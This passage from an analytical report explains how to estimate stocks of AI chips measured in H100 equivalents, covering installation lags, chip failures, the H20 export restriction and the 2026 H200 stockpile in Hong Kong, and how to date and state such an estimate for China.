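Chips also take time to install, so the number running lags behind the number sold. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running then, assuming that installation takes one quarter. On that assumption, the number running would reach 20 million on 31 March 2026. If installation takes two quarters, only about 12 million were running at the end of 2025. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut this to weeks by late that year. If other companies did the same, the number of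 running chips would briefly grow faster than sales. When chips go to a server maker first, the gap between sale and use can still be longer than the installation time.

### Retired chips

Estimates that add up past sales include chips that owners have since scrapped. If every chip lasts *L* years and the stock grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the share of past sales that has been scrapped is *g*^(−*L*).

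Failures matter more than old age in a young stock, because new chips fail too. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that failures had removed about 7 percent of computing power. For steady growth, the share lost to failures is

**share lost = failure rate ÷ (failure rate + ln *g*)**

At 3.3-fold growth, a loss of 7 percent corresponds to a failure rate of about 9 percent of working chips a year. The table applies that rate, and lifetimes of three and six years, to slower growth:

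| Growth per year | Scrapped if chips last three years | Scrapped if chips last six years | Lost if 9% of chips fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 58% | 33% | 33% |
| 1.5× | 30% | 9% | 18% |
| 2× | 13% | 2% | 11% |
| 3× | 4% | 0.1% | 8% |

Epoch AI calls the effect of depreciation negligible in its notes on the sales trend. That is reasonable for a growth rate, which a constant percentage loss leaves unchanged, but less so for a total. Losing seven percent of the world stock at the end of 2025 would remove about 1.4 million H100e, slightly more than all the chips China had bought legally or made itself.

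Rapid growth also makes old errors smaller relative to the total. If an analyst overestimated the 2024 stock by 10 percent but counted the following year's additions correctly, the error is only about 3 percent of the total once the stock has tripled. This effect disappears if growth slows. If chips last three to six years, the very large number delivered in 2025 will reach the end of their life between 2028 and 2031. If the stock is then growing by only 20 percent a year, assuming a three-year rather than a six-year life will change the estimate by more than a third.

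### The H20 restriction

The ageing rule assumes smooth growth, but policy can interrupt that growth within weeks. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, sales fell from about 362,000 chips in the first quarter to 153,000 in the second and 17,000 in the third.

An analyst who projected the first-quarter H20 figure forward at 2.5-fold growth a year would have expected just over 1 million H20s over the next two quarters. Epoch AI's table lists about 170,000. The difference is about 130,000 H100e, or roughly 6 percent of China's total stock at the end of the year. It would be a much larger share of Nvidia's official sales.

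Quarterly data also don't show exactly when the change happened. Many of the 153,000 chips in the second quarter were probably sold before the restriction took effect, but the model spreads a fiscal quarter's sales evenly over every day of the quarter.

### The H200 licences and the Hong Kong stockpile

The reopening of the Chinese market was harder to date. In December 2025 President Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of each sale. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the US government had licensed about ten companies by May 2026, but that the Chinese government required its own approval for each purchase. In mid-July a US trade official told Congress that very few chips had shipped. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each in the following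 weeks.

Chinese regulators wanted buyers to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong. Reuters, in a report that AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reprints, attributed the figure of about 600,000 H200s in storage there to two unnamed people. The table gives the numbers reported at each stage, with each H200 equal to one H100e:

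| Stage | H200s |
|---|---|
| US licences, if ten companies had the maximum reported allowance | 1,000,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 |
| Total that Beijing might approve, as reported in July 2026 | under 200,000 |
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August 2026 | about 20,000 |

An analyst who added the licensed chips to China's stock in May would have overstated it by up to a million H100e for at least six months. The stockpile figures are also easy to double count. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025 and 500,000 in August 2026, and many of these are probably the same chips that Reuters described in Hong Kong. If Nvidia has not yet booked their sale, they are also missing from world totals based on its revenue.

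If all 600,000 entered the mainland, they would raise the end-of-2025 estimate from 2.0 million to 2.6 million H100e, an increase of 30 percent. Across the estimate's range of 1.6 to 3.0 million, the increase would be 20 to 38 percent. But the chips would arrive in late 2026, and China's official computing capacity grew by 63 percent in the first nine months of that year. If the whole stock grew as much, it had reached about 3.3 million H100e by the end of September, and the stockpile would add 18 percent. At that pace, the stock would take about four months to grow by the same amount. The stockpile could arrive much faster, although the chips would need buildings and power before anyone could use them.

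Full entry looks unlikely in the near term. AsiaOne cites a report that Beijing wanted companies to use the H200 for training and to prioritize Chinese chips for inference. Imports capped at 200,000 chips would add only about 6 percent to the updated stock. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. A large legal inflow would probably push that price down months before it appeared in customs data.

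The total could also change because ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. Three million cards would add 300,000 H100e for every 0.1 H100e that each card provides. An estimate should include them only after they arrive.

### What a dated estimate should state

An estimate needs the date its data describe as well as its publication date. If its parts describe different dates, readers need the date of each part and the growth rate used to adjust them to a common date. Readers also need to know whether the chips were sold, delivered or running, and whether the analyst subtracted retired ones.

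A full statement of the estimate for China would give a stock of about 2.0 million H100e at rated 8-bit speed on 31 December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 3.0 million. The figure covers delivered chips on the mainland, including smuggled ones. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and does not subtract retired chips. A change in Chinese import approvals for the H200 would require a new estimate.

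The statement could also include an expiry date, the point at which normal growth carries the central estimate past the top of its original range:

**months until expiry = 12 × ln(upper end ÷ central estimate) ÷ ln *g***

The upper end of the estimate for China is 1.5 times the central figure. Official figures imply that the stock grew 1.9-fold a year in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, a stock that started at the central figure would have passed the upper end after about seven and a half months, in mid-August. More precise estimates go out of date sooner because less growth takes the stock outside their range. A world total with a margin of 15 percent lasts less than two months at 2.6-fold yearly growth.
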